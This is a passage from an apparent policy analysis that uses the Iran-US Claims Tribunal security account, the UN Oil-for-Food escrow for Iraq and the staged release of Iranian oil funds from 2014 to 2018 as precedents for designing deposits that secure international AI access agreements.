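Iran also had claims against the United States, but the Accords created no security account for them. If the tribunal ruled in Iran's favour, Iran had to rely on Washington to pay or try to enforce the award in another country's courts. In Case A28, the tribunal saw Iran's duty to replenish the security account for American claims as part of a balanced bargain, in which the United States had ended the lawsuits and released the assets. That bargain explains why Iran accepted the arrangement in 1981, but Iran still had no fund to collect from if the United States was slow to pay.

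One of Iran's claims is the closest thing in the Accords to a dispute over withheld technology. Before the revolution, Iran had sent military equipment it owned back to the United States for repair. In 1981 the US government told Iran that it could not license the equipment for export. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal*, the tribunal ruled in 1988 that the refusal was lawful, because the United States had promised to return Iranian property only as far as its existing laws allowed. The tribunal also held that the United States had to compensate Iran for the equipment it kept, and the two governments later settled the claim.

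A state that promises access to AI would probably want a similar exception for its export laws. If it got one, it could withhold chips or model weights without breaking its promise. Its deposit would then secure very little, unless the agreement also made the state forfeit the deposit for a lawful refusal.

### The $400 million arms trust fund

In the 1960s and 1970s, Iran was the largest customer of the US government's Foreign Military Sales programme. It paid into a trust fund, which the US government used to pay American contractors as they worked on Iran's orders. In February 1979, days before the revolution succeeded, the two governments agreed to stop these payments, cancel many of the orders, and move the unspent money into an account that earned interest. According to Brookings' *The United States, Iran, and $1.7 billion*, no US administration ever moved it into one.

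Iran took its claim for the money to the tribunal in the early 1980s, when the fund held $600 million. The George H. W. Bush administration returned $200 million in 1990, but the other $400 million stayed in the United States through about 40 rounds of negotiations. In 2015 Iran pressed the tribunal to schedule full hearings on the arms claims and asked for a preliminary ruling.

The two governments settled in January 2016. The United States agreed to pay the $400 million plus about $1.3 billion in interest. It paid in cash because, officials said, many banks were reluctant to handle transfers to Iran. On January 17, an official of Iran's central bank collected the $400 million in Geneva in Swiss francs. The interest reached Iran in euro banknotes through the Dutch central bank. None of the $1.7 billion went into the security account.

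Washington did eventually pay, with interest. It had also settled before. McAsey notes two earlier payments to Iran in the same case, of $7.8 million and $278 million. In 2016 the United States paid without waiting for a ruling. The Jewish Press (2016) quotes a State Department statement that cited "litigation risk" and said the settlement prevented Iran from seeking a larger award. The tribunal could therefore put some pressure on a government that had paid no deposit, at least when a ruling seemed possible.

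But Iran waited 37 years after the 1979 agreement for the payment, and the United States had a large say in when it came. The payment began on the same weekend that the Iran nuclear deal took effect and Iran released five Americans. US officials said the three were formally unrelated but acknowledged wanting to use the diplomatic momentum. Critics called the payment a ransom. Even if it was not, Washington had political reasons to pay that weekend that it had lacked for most of the previous 37 years.

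The delay also cost the US government only interest, as with the withheld payment in the example of State A and State B, and the rate was low. An annual rate of about 4 percent turns $400 million into $1.7 billion in 37 years, and the true rate was lower if some of the interest was for the $200 million that Iran had received in 1990. The US government paid more than 4 percent on its own ten-year bonds throughout the 1980s and 1990s, so keeping Iran's money cost it less than borrowing the same amount from investors.

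Keeping the money in the United States also exposed it to American politics. A 2000 law called for the fund to be used to pay court judgments that Americans had won against Iran. Congress instead paid those Americans $400 million from other public money, and the US government took over their claims. When the 2016 settlement became controversial, several members of Congress questioned whether the fund's $400 million had still been available to return to Iran. A custodian in a third country would have been less exposed to such a dispute.

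A security account might not have got Iran its money much sooner. The arms dispute covered 1,126 large contracts and was far more complicated than a claim like Sperry's, and an account could not have made the tribunal rule faster. Iran could also have pressed harder before 2015. But an account would have paid Iran as soon as there was an award, whether or not the timing suited Washington, giving Iran the kind of protection the United States already had for American claims.

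Iran failed to top up the account, and the United States failed to open one that earned interest. Both obligations required a government to set aside money, which no third party could do on its behalf. The tribunal could find Iran in breach afterwards, and the United States eventually paid for the interest it owed, but nobody could make either government act on time.

### The tribunal and the account today

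The tribunal has resolved all the private claims, and only disputes between the two governments remain, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Case A-34*, a legal commentary from May 2026. The tribunal held hearings on the largest of Iran's claims in 2019 and had not ruled by February 2026, according to an article from The Times on Mondaq. In another case, in 2020, it ordered the United States to pay Iran about $29 million and return some property, including a Stradivarius violin. It is unclear how far the United States has complied.

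The remaining work could take decades. In 2016, McAsey multiplied a departing judge's estimate of five years per case by the about 14 cases or parts of cases that remained, and arrived at 70 years. Even the seven years that the tribunal took over Case A28 would be far too long for a receiving state to wait for a ruling on late access to an AI model, because the model would be obsolete by then.

VOI's *Iran Files Lawsuit Against the US to Arbitrate Court* reports that Iran filed another claim in early 2026, seeking full compensation for the American attacks on its nuclear facilities in June 2025. Doughty Street Chambers doubts that the tribunal will reach it soon. The tribunal takes cases between the two governments in order and has yet to decide one that Iran brought in 1996 over sanctions and alleged covert operations.

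The security account also appears to be open. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Exchange of Notes between the Governments of the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (1981) lists no end date for the agreement with Algeria that supports the account. The 2004 decision seems to be the tribunal's last ruling on the duty to replenish the account, and neither the current balance nor any later payment into it appears to be public.

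Iran will get back the money left in the account when the tribunal's president certifies that Iran has paid every award against it. In 2003, Iran named the American counterclaim as the only matter still outstanding. That counterclaim was part of the same case as the arms trust fund, and McAsey thought the 2016 settlement might have ended the whole case. If it did, and no other American claim is pending, the president's certificate may be all that is still needed to release the money.

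## The Oil-for-Food escrow account for Iraq, 1996–2003

Iran could let the security account run down because it decided whether to make each new deposit. The United Nations avoided that weakness in the account it opened for Iraq in 1996. Companies that bought Iraqi oil under the Oil-for-Food Programme paid the UN instead of Iraq, so every sale under the programme added to the account. The account took in about $64 billion in under seven years. The rules barred the Iraqi government from receiving any of that money in cash, but some reached it anyway, and the government made much more from oil it sold outside the programme.

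Most of the evidence comes from two investigations. In 2004 the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, appointed the Independent Inquiry Committee under Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Its reports include *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005). The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, published the other main account, *Lessons Learned from Oil for Food Program Indicate the Need to Strengthen* (2006).

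### Why Iraq refused in 1991 and agreed in 1996

The UN Security Council banned most trade with Iraq in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. When the war ended in 1991, the Council kept the ban in place until Iraq gave up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and some of its missiles. The ban worked like a withheld payment, because Iraq would regain its oil income once it disarmed. Rolf Ekeus, who led the UN weapons inspectors, therefore expected Iraqi officials to move quickly. Instead, Ekeus told the Independent Inquiry Committee, they "decided to take the slow road", even though Iraq was losing its oil income.

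In August and September 1991, the Council passed Resolutions 706 and 712, which offered to let Iraq sell up to $1.6 billion of oil over six months to pay for food, medicine and other civilian needs. Buyers would pay into a UN escrow account, a sanctions committee would approve each sale, and the UN would supervise the distribution of the goods. Thirty percent of the money would go to victims of the invasion.

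Iraq refused, calling the offer an infringement of its sovereignty. According to GAO, it also rejected a plan for UN agents to review contracts at its oil ministry. The Independent Inquiry Committee adds that Iraq refused partly for a tactical reason, fearing that if the UN relieved the suffering of its people, the Council would feel less pressure to lift the sanctions altogether.

Talks began in January 1992 and repeatedly broke down. By early 1995, support for easing the sanctions was growing in the Council, and the United States led a successful effort to pass Resolution 986, which it hoped Iraq would find easier to accept. The new resolution let Iraq sell $1 billion of oil every 90 days. Iraq rejected this too, because it still hoped to have the sanctions lifted completely. In the summer of 1995, General Hussein Kamel, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, defected. The disclosures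 that followed ended any prospect of the Council lifting the sanctions soon. Iraq now had little to gain by holding out, and it signed an agreement with the UN on May 20, 1996.

The UN had made an important concession to get that signature. In 1991, the secretary-general had considered having the UN or an independent agent trade the oil and buy the goods, but decided this would be impractical and left it to Iraq. The plan for UN agents at the oil ministry was meant to prevent abuse, but the 1996 agreement dropped it and let Iraq negotiate directly with its buyers and most of its suppliers. The UN had strong reasons to accept. It had reported that the average Iraqi was eating about 1,275 calories a day, when the standard requirement was 2,100. But Iraq's freedom to choose its trading partners later made it possible to take money out of the programme.

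### Following the money from a barrel

A company that wanted Iraqi oil first negotiated a contract with Iraq's state oil marketing company. UN oil experts, known as overseers, checked that the contract used the approved price for that month. The buyer's bank then issued a letter of credit, promising to pay the UN account at Banque Nationale de Paris (BNP) in New York once certain conditions were met. Inspectors working for the UN measured the oil as a tanker loaded it at one of two approved ports, and the full contract price went into the account.

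The UN then divided the money by fixed percentages:

| Use | Share from 1996 | Share from December 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Goods for central and southern Iraq | 53% | 59% |
| Goods for the Kurdish north | 13% | 13% |
| Compensation for victims of the invasion | 30% | 25% |
| UN administration | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Weapons inspections | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The first column adds up to 99 percent, probably because of rounding. If a barrel sold for $20 in 1997, $6 went to compensation, $13.20 went to goods for the Iraqi people, and most of the rest covered the UN's costs.

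To spend its share, the Iraqi government submitted a distribution plan to the secretary-general for each six-month phase and signed contracts with suppliers. Each contract needed UN approval. When the goods reached the border, inspectors checked them against the paperwork, and BNP then paid the supplier. The government distributed the goods in central and southern Iraq. In the north, where Saddam Hussein's government had mistreated the Kurds, nine UN agencies ran the programme, although the government still bought food and medicine in bulk for the whole country.

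The first oil left Iraq in December 1996 and the first goods arrived in March 1997. The Council raised the limit on oil sales from $2 billion to $5.256 billion per phase in 1998 and abolished it in December 1999. By 2003, Iraq had sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies, at an average of about $18.70 a barrel. Interest and currency gains brought the total to $69.5 billion, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Interim Report* (2005). Of this, $18 billion went to compensation and $1.4 billion to UN administration. The UN returned $372 million of its administrative share that it did not need.

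### The choice of bank

The 1996 agreement let the secretary-general, then Boutros Boutros-Ghali, choose the custodian after consulting Iraq. The UN treasury listed 16 qualified banks. BNP was not among them, but Iraq named it as a preferred bank, and the UN added it to the short list even though it did not meet the treasury's criteria. Four banks submitted proposals. The treasury ranked Credit Suisse first in every category, but BNP got the contract.

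The Independent Inquiry Committee found no UN document explaining why BNP was chosen. The United States had objected to a Swiss bank, partly because Switzerland was not yet a UN member and might have been hard to hold to a Security Council resolution. Boutros-Ghali said that the United States and Iraq had both agreed to BNP, and he called the choice "a political decision".

This was poor procurement, but it does not explain Iraq's illicit money, which companies paid into other accounts, including ones that Iraq controlled in Jordan. A custodian that both sides accept also has some value, even if another bank offers better service, because Iraq might otherwise have refused again. A stronger criticism is that the UN told the other banks they were competing and then decided on different grounds.

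### Who could block a contract

All 15 members of the Security Council sat on the sanctions committee. The committee decided by consensus, a stricter rule than the Council's own, which requires nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. Most contracts went ahead because no member objected within the time limit, which was two days for food or medicine and seven days for most other goods. But any member could put a contract on hold, and the others could not outvote it.

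The United States was responsible for about 90 percent of the holds. GAO reports that about 60 American officials checked contracts for "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian goods with possible military uses. These checks helped keep military equipment out of Iraq but also delayed ordinary goods, and the number of American and British holds became a constant source of argument at the UN. A country that imposed a hold faced no financial penalty for the delay, whether or not its concern was justified.

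The Council responded by reducing the number of contracts that the committee had to review. From December 1999, the UN office running the programme could approve food, medical supplies and some other civilian goods itself. In May 2002, the Council replaced the rule that Iraq could import nothing without specific permission. Iraq could now import anything that was not a weapon or on a list of controlled items, and only the listed items went to the committee.

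Security reviews could cause similar delays in an AI access deal. To limit them, the two states could follow the 2002 reform and agree in advance on a list of models or chips that need a review, letting everything else go ahead. The most advanced models would almost certainly be on the list, so disputes over them would remain, but the state that promised access could not hold up the whole deal over one of them.

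Because the committee acted by consensus, any member could block a shipment, but the committee struggled to act against abuse. Its rules called for at least four oil overseers, but three had resigned by June 1999 and the members could not agree on replacements. For 14 months, a single overseer checked billions of dollars of oil sales. The rules required the committee to act on reported violations only if they involved arms trafficking. In 1999, Brazil's ambassador, then president of the Council, proposed that sanctions committees take "strict action" on violations. The Independent Inquiry Committee found no sign that the Iraq committee ever discussed the proposal.

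Iraq also used its oil to seek support on the Security Council. Iraqi officials told investigators they favoured companies from countries that seemed sympathetic to ending the sanctions. Russian companies bought more than $19.3 billion of oil, nearly a third of the total, and French and Chinese companies also bought large amounts. American companies ranked 26th among buyers, although 36 percent of the oil went to the United States.

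From 1998, Iraq also gave individuals oil "allocations", which were rights to buy oil that the holder could pass to a trading company, presumably for a commission. The inquiry found that Benon Sevan, the UN official in charge of the programme, had secretly obtained allocations for a small trading company and made nearly $150,000 from them. Sevan denied the accusation, according to the Council on Foreign Relations overview *The Impact of the UN Oil-for-Food Scandal*.

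It is hard to say how much these favours changed any country's vote, since Russia, France and China had other reasons to oppose the sanctions. But the arrangement was plainly risky, because the UN held Iraq's money to limit what its government could do, while that government could still direct billions of dollars of business to the countries that enforced the limits.

### How money leaked through the account

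Iraq had two ways of making money from transactions that the UN had approved. One was to add a surcharge to its oil. If the UN approved a price slightly below the market price, the buyer could resell the oil at a profit and pay part of that profit to Iraq. The UN account still received the full contract price, so nothing looked wrong in its books.

Iraq began asking for 10 cents a barrel in about August 2000. In November it asked the UN for 1.5 euros a barrel, paid outside the escrow account, to cover production costs. The request had some logic, because the programme gave Iraq no cash for those costs. But the sanctions committee considered such payments a breach of the sanctions and did not act on the request. By the end of the month, Iraq had decided to demand 50 cents a barrel from every buyer.

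The United States and Britain used the consensus rule to counter the surcharges. From October 2001, they withheld approval of each month's price until the month was over, and then approved it only if it matched the actual market price. Buyers could no longer count on a price low enough to leave room for a surcharge. Iraq had collected about $229 million in surcharges by the time they ended in 2002.

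An AI access deal might use the same method. Under the parity that Leicht favours, the standard for the promised model would be set on the delivery date, so the state that made the promise could not meet it with a model that had become outdated since then.

The second method, kickbacks, made Iraq far more money. Suppose a supplier would normally charge $1 million for a shipment of trucks. Iraq would agree to a price of $1.1 million, the UN account would pay the supplier the full amount, and the supplier would send $100,000 back to Iraq. This turned money restricted to approved goods into cash that Iraq could spend on anything. Iraq disguised the kickbacks as fees for transport inside the country, starting in 1999, and for "after-sales service", usually 10 percent, starting in 2000.

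The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005) traced kickbacks on the contracts of 2,253 of the 3,614 companies that sold goods to Iraq, and surcharges on the contracts of 139 of the 248 oil buyers. The inquiry warned that these companies had not necessarily made or even known about the payments, because an agent or a later buyer might have made them. The largest supplier, the Australian Wheat Board, allegedly paid more than $200 million.

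Price checks should have caught many of the kickbacks, but responsibility for the checks was unclear. The sanctions committee looked for weapons, and the UN office that examined prices had no clear authority to reject a contract for being too expensive. An official there told GAO that the office's database listed specific concerns about price or value for roughly 70 of its about 30,000 contracts. The office approved more than half of those 70.

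Warnings also failed to reach the people who could act on them. In December 2000, one of Sevan's division directors told him about alleged kickbacks and recommended informing the sanctions committee. Britain asked for a written report, but the inquiry found no evidence that the office submitted one. The UN's internal auditors did not review the goods contracts for central and southern Iraq. They had two to six people working on the programme, but the inquiry thought it should have had more than 160 at its peak.

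Surcharges and kickbacks together brought Iraq about $1.8 billion by the inquiry's estimate, less than 3 percent of the oil money that passed through the account. Most of the rest was spent as the rules required. The UN reported that Iraqis' average calorie intake almost doubled during the programme and that malnutrition among children under five fell by more than half. The $1.8 billion excludes other losses. A US Senate subcommittee estimated, from anecdotal evidence, that Iraq made another $2.1 billion by accepting substandard goods at full price and sharing the difference with suppliers.

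### Oil that bypassed the account

Iraq made most of its illicit money by selling oil outside the programme. Trucks carried the oil to Jordan and Turkey, ships carried it through the Persian Gulf, and from late 2000 a pipeline took up to 200,000 barrels a day to Syria. The escrow rules had no effect on these sales because the money never entered the account.

GAO compared its own estimates with those of the inquiry and the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that investigated Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion. The figures cover only the years of the programme and are in billions of dollars:

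| Source of illicit revenue | GAO | Iraq Survey Group | Independent Inquiry Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surcharges on oil | 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Kickbacks on goods | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Smuggling and other trade outside the programme | 5.7 | 6.8 | 8.4 |
| Total | 10.1 | 8.5 | 10.2 |

GAO's widely quoted range of $7.4 billion to $12.8 billion comes from adding up the lowest figures in each row, then the highest. None of the three investigations reached a total as high as $12.8 billion. The two lower estimates of surcharges and kickbacks are more convincing than GAO's because they draw on Iraqi records. GAO assumed an average surcharge of 25 cents a barrel from 1997, three years before Iraq began asking for one, according to the inquiry. About 80 percent of the illicit money bypassed the account, according to the other two sets of estimates.

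The sanctions committee knew about much of this trade, including the oil sales to Jordan and Turkey, which it took no direct action to stop. Jordan was an American ally that depended on Iraqi oil, and successive US administrations exempted both countries from the penalties under US law for breaking the sanctions. A US-led naval force patrolled the Gulf but caught only about a quarter of the oil smuggled through it, according to the Defense Department.

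Some smugglers used the programme's own ports. The tanker Essex twice took on extra oil after inspectors had certified its cargo and left. Iraq had not installed a working meter at its Gulf terminal, so inspectors had to calculate each cargo's size from measurements of the ship's tanks. The inspection company had told the UN about the missing meters at the start of the programme. Iraq later included a meter in its plans but never asked for bids to supply one.

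A better-run escrow account would have prevented some of the kickbacks but very little of the smuggling. To stop the smuggling, the Security Council would have had to act against Iraq's neighbours, which its members were unwilling to do. An AI access deal that relied on revenue from chip sales or model subscriptions would have a similar weakness if the promising state could sell the same products through another company or country. A deposit paid in advance avoids this problem because the custodian already holds the money.

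### The compensation fund

The compensation share needed much less supervision because Iraq did not choose who received the money or sign contracts with them, so it could not ask them for kickbacks. The Security Council had set up the UN Compensation Commission in 1991 to pay people, companies and governments for losses caused by the invasion of Kuwait. For its first few years, the commission depended on advances from the UN, voluntary contributions and Iraqi oil proceeds that governments had frozen. Resolution 986 gave it 30 percent of the oil money in the account.

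The commission received about 2.7 million claims totaling $353 billion. It awarded $52.5 billion to more than 1.5 million claimants and gave priority to individuals and families. Someone forced to leave Iraq or Kuwait could receive a fixed $2,500, or $4,000 if they agreed not to make any other claim. By January 2006, the commission had paid out $20.3 billion.

The evidence that automatic deductions worked is stronger than the evidence that discretionary spending failed. In the Kurdish north, UN agencies had a lot of discretion over how they spent their share, and some of them spent it badly. Auditors found more than 400 problems, including 51 generators that sat unused for about 18 months. Thieves also took $300,000 from one agency's office. But this waste and theft did not put cash in the hands of the Iraqi government. Kickbacks were a danger wherever that government chose the supplier,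 which included the bulk food and medicine contracts for the north.

The commission also had to use discretion in deciding whom to pay and how much. UN auditors questioned $419 million of awards to Kuwait, citing duplicate payments, calculation errors and weak evidence. The commission disputed most of these findings, and the UN's lawyers agreed that the auditors had no authority over its legal judgments. As of February 2005, the commission had agreed to reduce its awards by only about $3.3 million. An automatic deduction can guarantee that money reaches a fund, but someone still has to judge the claims on it. The same would be true of a deposit that shrank with each month of delay.

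Iraq could still reduce the money raised by the deduction. Oil sold outside the programme contributed nothing to the fund. At the programme's rates of 25 to 30 percent, the smuggled oil would have added roughly $1.4 billion to $2.5 billion. Surcharges also reduced the fund's income slightly, because they depended on Iraq underpricing the oil it sold through the programme.

The Security Council could change the percentage whenever its members agreed to. It cut the commission's share to 25 percent in 2000, to leave more for goods, and to 5 percent in 2003, after the invasion that overthrew Saddam Hussein. At that point, most of the larger awards to companies and governments were still unpaid. GAO calculated in 2006 that Iraq would finish paying between 2017 and 2020, but payments stopped for several years from 2014, while Iraq was fighting the Islamic State group. The commission made its last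 payment in January 2022, almost 31 years after the war in Kuwait ended, bringing the total to about $52.4 billion.

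## Iranian oil money released in installments, 2014–2018

After 2012, Iran lost free use of its oil money, as Iraq had when the UN held its oil revenue. Iran's money stayed in banks in the countries that bought the oil, with no international body in charge of it. The banks would not send it to Iran because the United States threatened to penalize them if they did. From 2014, the United States let Iran receive some of it in installments in return for limits on its nuclear programme.

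The United States corresponds to the promising state in an AI access deal, except that it promised access to money instead of technology. Iran corresponds to the receiving state because it had to restrain itself before it got anything. The United States put up no deposit, so the episode shows how well such a bargain holds without one.

### How Iran's money got stuck

At the end of 2011, the United States passed a law aimed at foreign banks that did business with Iran's central bank. Section 1245 of the law required the president to bar such a bank from opening accounts in the United States, or to strictly limit the accounts it had. A large bank needs those accounts to make payments in dollars, so the threat worked even on banks outside American jurisdiction. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* describes an exception that let a country's banks keep paying for Iranian oil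 if the country had significantly cut its purchases. By February 2013, 20 countries and territories had qualified, including China, India, Japan and South Korea.

A second law then stopped Iran from bringing home the money it still earned. As OFAC's *What does section 504 of the TRA do?* (2013) explains, a bank that wanted to use the exception now had to credit Iran's money to an account in the buyer's own country and keep it there. (OFAC is the Office of Foreign Assets Control, the part of the US Treasury that enforces sanctions.)

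Suppose a South Korean refinery bought $100 million of Iranian oil. It would pay the money into an account for Iran at a South Korean bank. According to Iran Watch's *Questions Relating to the Implementation of Section 504* (2013), a copy of the Treasury's guidance, Iran could spend the money on goods made in South Korea, or on food, medicine and medical devices from anywhere. Iran could not withdraw cash, buy German machinery or move the balance to a bank in Dubai.

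By January 2014, sanctions blocked or restricted about $100 billion of Iran's foreign exchange holdings. The money was held by the banks where oil buyers had paid, not by the United States, and nobody had signed an escrow agreement for it. Washington controlled these banks because it could restrict their American business. Central banks were less exposed because they generally don't keep the American accounts the law targeted. Even so, the Bank of Japan, which held a substantial part of the money, sent none to Iran until Washington allowed it.

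### The schedule for $4.2 billion

On November 24, 2013, Iran reached an interim agreement, the Joint Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It took effect on January 20, 2014, and was to last six months while the governments negotiated a permanent deal. Iran would stop enriching uranium above 5 percent, install no more centrifuges (the machines that enrich it), and do no further work on its unfinished reactor at Arak. Iran also held uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent, which is much closer to bomb material than ordinary reactor fuel is. It would dilute half of this uranium to 5 percent or less and convert the rest into an oxide that is harder to enrich further.

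In return, Iran got temporary relief from some sanctions and access to $4.2 billion of its own money. OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions Relating to the Temporary Sanctions Relief* (2014) set out the payments:

| Date in 2014 | Amount | Specific condition |
|---|---|---|
| February 1 | $550 million | None |
| March 1 | $450 million | Half of the required dilution complete |
| March 7 | $550 million | None |
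| April 10 | $550 million | None |
| April 15 | $450 million | All of the required dilution complete |
| May 14 | $550 million | None |
| June 17 | $550 million | None |
| July 20 | $550 million | All of Iran's commitments fulfilled |

Every payment also depended on Iran keeping its commitments in general. The $550 million payments arrived roughly every 34 days, so neither side had to trust the other with much at once. If the United States had stopped paying after the first month, Iran would have lost a few weeks of nuclear work and some uranium enriched to 20 percent. Iran would have kept only the installments already paid if it had cheated.

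### From diluted uranium to a bank transfer

The March 1 payment shows how the process worked. Iran first diluted the uranium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, then checked that it had done so. Its inspectors could visit Iran's enrichment plants every day, rather than every few weeks as before. If the IAEA confirmed the dilution, the US government could write to the sending and receiving banks to say it would not penalize them for this transfer. Both banks risked sanctions if they moved the money without that letter.

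According to a White House summary in The Iran Primer's *White House* (2014), the IAEA was "solely responsible" for verifying the nuclear steps. But the United States and its partners used the IAEA's report to determine for themselves whether Iran was complying, as a US official explained in Iran Watch's *Briefing on Iran and Implementation of the Joint Plan of Action* (2014). On January 20, they made that decision within hours of receiving the report.

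If Washington had rejected a favourable IAEA report, or accepted it but been slow to write to the banks, Iran could not have turned to anyone with the power to order the payment. The agreement's Joint Commission met at least monthly, but it referred decisions to senior diplomats from the same governments. Under the Algiers Accords, by contrast, a tribunal's award led to payment whether or not Iran agreed. In an AI access deal, an independent inspector would help the receiving state prove its restraint, but that state would still have to wait for access if the promising state kept the final decision.

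Delaying the payments would not have directly cost Washington any money, because the funds were Iran's and were held in other countries' banks. But Iran could then have stopped diluting uranium or restarted its centrifuges, and Washington wanted both the interim limits and a permanent agreement. These incentives were enough to keep the payments going.

### Money that arrived but stayed in the bank

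The first payment was due on a Saturday and went through early the following week. Takemoto and Yamaguchi (2014) reported in *Japan makes first oil payment to Iran in a year* that $550 million had moved from an account at the Bank of Japan to an Iranian central bank account in Switzerland. In April, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the installments were arriving as agreed, according to Radio Zamaneh's *Easing of sanctions brings latest release of frozen Iranian assets*. Araghchi had helped negotiate the deal and had a reason to defend it, but Iran would also have had good reason to complain about a missed payment. Press TV (2014), an Iranian state broadcaster, later reported that Iran had received the full $4.2 billion in eight installments.

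Iran had trouble spending the money once it was in its account. In April 2014, International Business Times cited a Wall Street Journal report that the first $550 million was still in the Swiss bank two months after it arrived. Banks were afraid of breaking the remaining sanctions, especially as the talks might fail. Western officials said Iran was partly to blame because it had been slow to tell banks where to send the money and what it was for.

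At the end of May, Akbar Torkan, an adviser to Iran's president, said Iran had been able to withdraw "less than 50 percent" of the money, according to Trend's *Iran hampered over release of frozen oil revenues, says official* (2014). The schedule called for $3.1 billion of transfers by then. If Torkan meant half of the full $4.2 billion, Iran had withdrawn less than $2.1 billion, and at least $1 billion remained in accounts that Iran could supposedly use.

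Araghchi and Torkan could both be right, because the United States had permitted the transfers as promised but had not promised that a bank would be willing to handle the money afterwards. US officials wrote more letters to reassure banks, but a letter about one payment could not remove the general fear of dealing with Iran. Farhad Alavi, a sanctions lawyer quoted in FDD's *Sanctions Are Eased; Iran Sees Little Relief* (2014), said the country had become "kryptonite for banks and shippers and insurance companies".

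An AI access deal could go wrong in the same way. A promising state could license a shipment of chips on time while its manufacturers, insurers or cloud companies held back for fear of breaking some other rule. If the licence triggered the deposit's return, the promising state would get its money back even though the receiving state had no chips. The receiving state would do better to insist that the deposit be returned only once it had chips it could run.

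Iran was late with one of its steps. It had agreed to cap its stock of uranium enriched to 5 percent or less, and needed a new plant to convert the excess to oxide. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Joint Plan of Action* records that Iran planned to open the plant in December 2013 but did not finish building it until May. Meanwhile, the stock grew from about 7,600 to 8,475 kilograms. The payments continued, apparently because the cap applied only at the end of the six months. By July, the United States and the IAEA both judged that Iran had met the cap. The deadline gave Iran time to recover from the construction delay, but the other side would not have known until July if Iran was going to miss the cap.

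### The extensions

The governments failed to reach a permanent agreement by July 2014 and extended the interim deal twice. Iran received further payments at the same average rate of $700 million a month:

| Period | Length | Amount | Number of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July 2014 | 6 months | $4.2 billion | 8 |
| July to November 2014 | 4 months | $2.8 billion | 6 |
| November 2014 to June 2015 | 7 months | $4.9 billion | 10 |

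During the first extension, Iran had to keep its programme frozen and also process some of its enriched uranium. According to Iran Watch's *Summary of Understandings Related to the Implementation and Extension* (2014), it would make 25 kilograms of its 20 percent uranium oxide into reactor fuel, which is harder to turn into bomb material, and convert at least three tonnes of very slightly enriched uranium back to natural uranium.

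The money came from several countries. Azernews reported that the last two payments of the first extension were $500 million from South Korea, sent to an account in Oman, and $400 million from India, sent to the United Arab Emirates. Azernews' *Tehran gets new tranche of frozen assets* gives the second extension's schedule and reports the fifth of its ten payments. Iran was to receive $11.9 billion over the three periods. The installments continued after the governments reached the permanent agreement in July 2015, because its main sanctions relief had not yet begun.

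Iran stood to gain far more from a permanent deal than from more monthly installments, which limited any incentive to drag out the talks. US officials estimated that oil sanctions would cost Iran $30 billion in the first six months ($5 billion a month) and another $15 billion during the four-month extension ($3.75 billion a month), several times what Iran was getting. The officials had a reason to choose high figures, since they were trying to convince Congress that they had given little away, but even half the estimated cost would have far exceeded the installments.

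### Implementation Day

Under the permanent agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran again had to act first. It removed about two thirds of its centrifuges and sent nearly all its enriched uranium abroad. On January 16, 2016, known as Implementation Day, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps, and the United States lifted its main nuclear sanctions.

This time there was no payment schedule. The United States waived the rule that had kept oil money in the buying countries, and Iran then had to find banks that would move it. Estimates of $100 billion or more included all the money that sanctions had restricted, but Iran could not spend all of it. US officials said that Iran had already committed much of the money, for example to projects in China.

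Moon of Alabama (2016), a blog hostile to American policy, contrasted the $55 billion the US government had expected to unfreeze with the $3 billion it said Iran had received by April. The blog also quoted a New York Times editorial that put Iran's accessible reserves at about $50 billion. The two larger figures are estimates of what Iran was legally free to use, while the $3 billion is what it had managed to get in three months.

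China Daily (2020) reported that during 2016 Iran gained access to more than $6.4 billion in oil payments from India, with European banks handling the transfers. This was more than twice the April figure of $3 billion, which shows how slowly the money moved at first but understates what Iran eventually received.

Banks had good reasons to hesitate. American banks still could not do most business with Iran, which made dollar payments difficult. The United States had also kept its terrorism sanctions, including those on companies linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, so a foreign bank might unknowingly serve a customer still under sanctions.

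The US government sometimes tried to help Iran move its money. Iran had $5.7 billion in Omani rials at Oman's Bank Muscat and wanted euros, and the practical route was to change the rials into dollars first. PBS's *Secret Obama-era permit let Iran convert funds to dollars* describes a licence that the Treasury issued in February 2016 to allow this. The government could not persuade American banks to take part, and the conversion did not go ahead that way.

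Iran probably gained more from selling oil again than from recovering old payments. The Congressional Research Service put Iran's exports at about 1.06 million barrels a day during the interim deal and 2.45 million when the United States left the JCPOA. At $50 a barrel, the difference would be about $25 billion a year. But this income depended on the United States continuing to waive its sanctions.

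### Why leaving cost no deposit

The waivers had to be renewed regularly, and the one for section 1245 lasted at most 120 days. President Donald Trump, who took office in January 2017, renewed it for the last time on January 12, 2018, and it was due to expire on May 12. On May 8, Trump announced that the United States would leave the agreement, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. The rule that kept oil money in the buying countries took effect again on November 5.

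The United States forfeited no money when it withdrew from the nuclear deal because it had not put any at risk. All the blocked funds belonged to Iran, so cutting off access to them punished Iran and restored Washington's leverage. The withdrawal also angered the European governments that had helped negotiate the deal. Iran had no fund to claim against, and its main response was to resume the activity that the deal was meant to prevent, exceeding the nuclear limits from 2019.

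Suppose the United States had instead paid a $5 billion deposit in 2016, to be forfeited to Iran if the United States restored sanctions while the IAEA was still confirming Iran's compliance. The breach would have been easy to prove, since Trump publicly announced the decision to restore sanctions. But the deposit would not have covered the slow transfers of 2014 and 2016, because the United States had formally permitted them. A deposit against late AI access would have to cover that kind of delay as well as open withdrawal.

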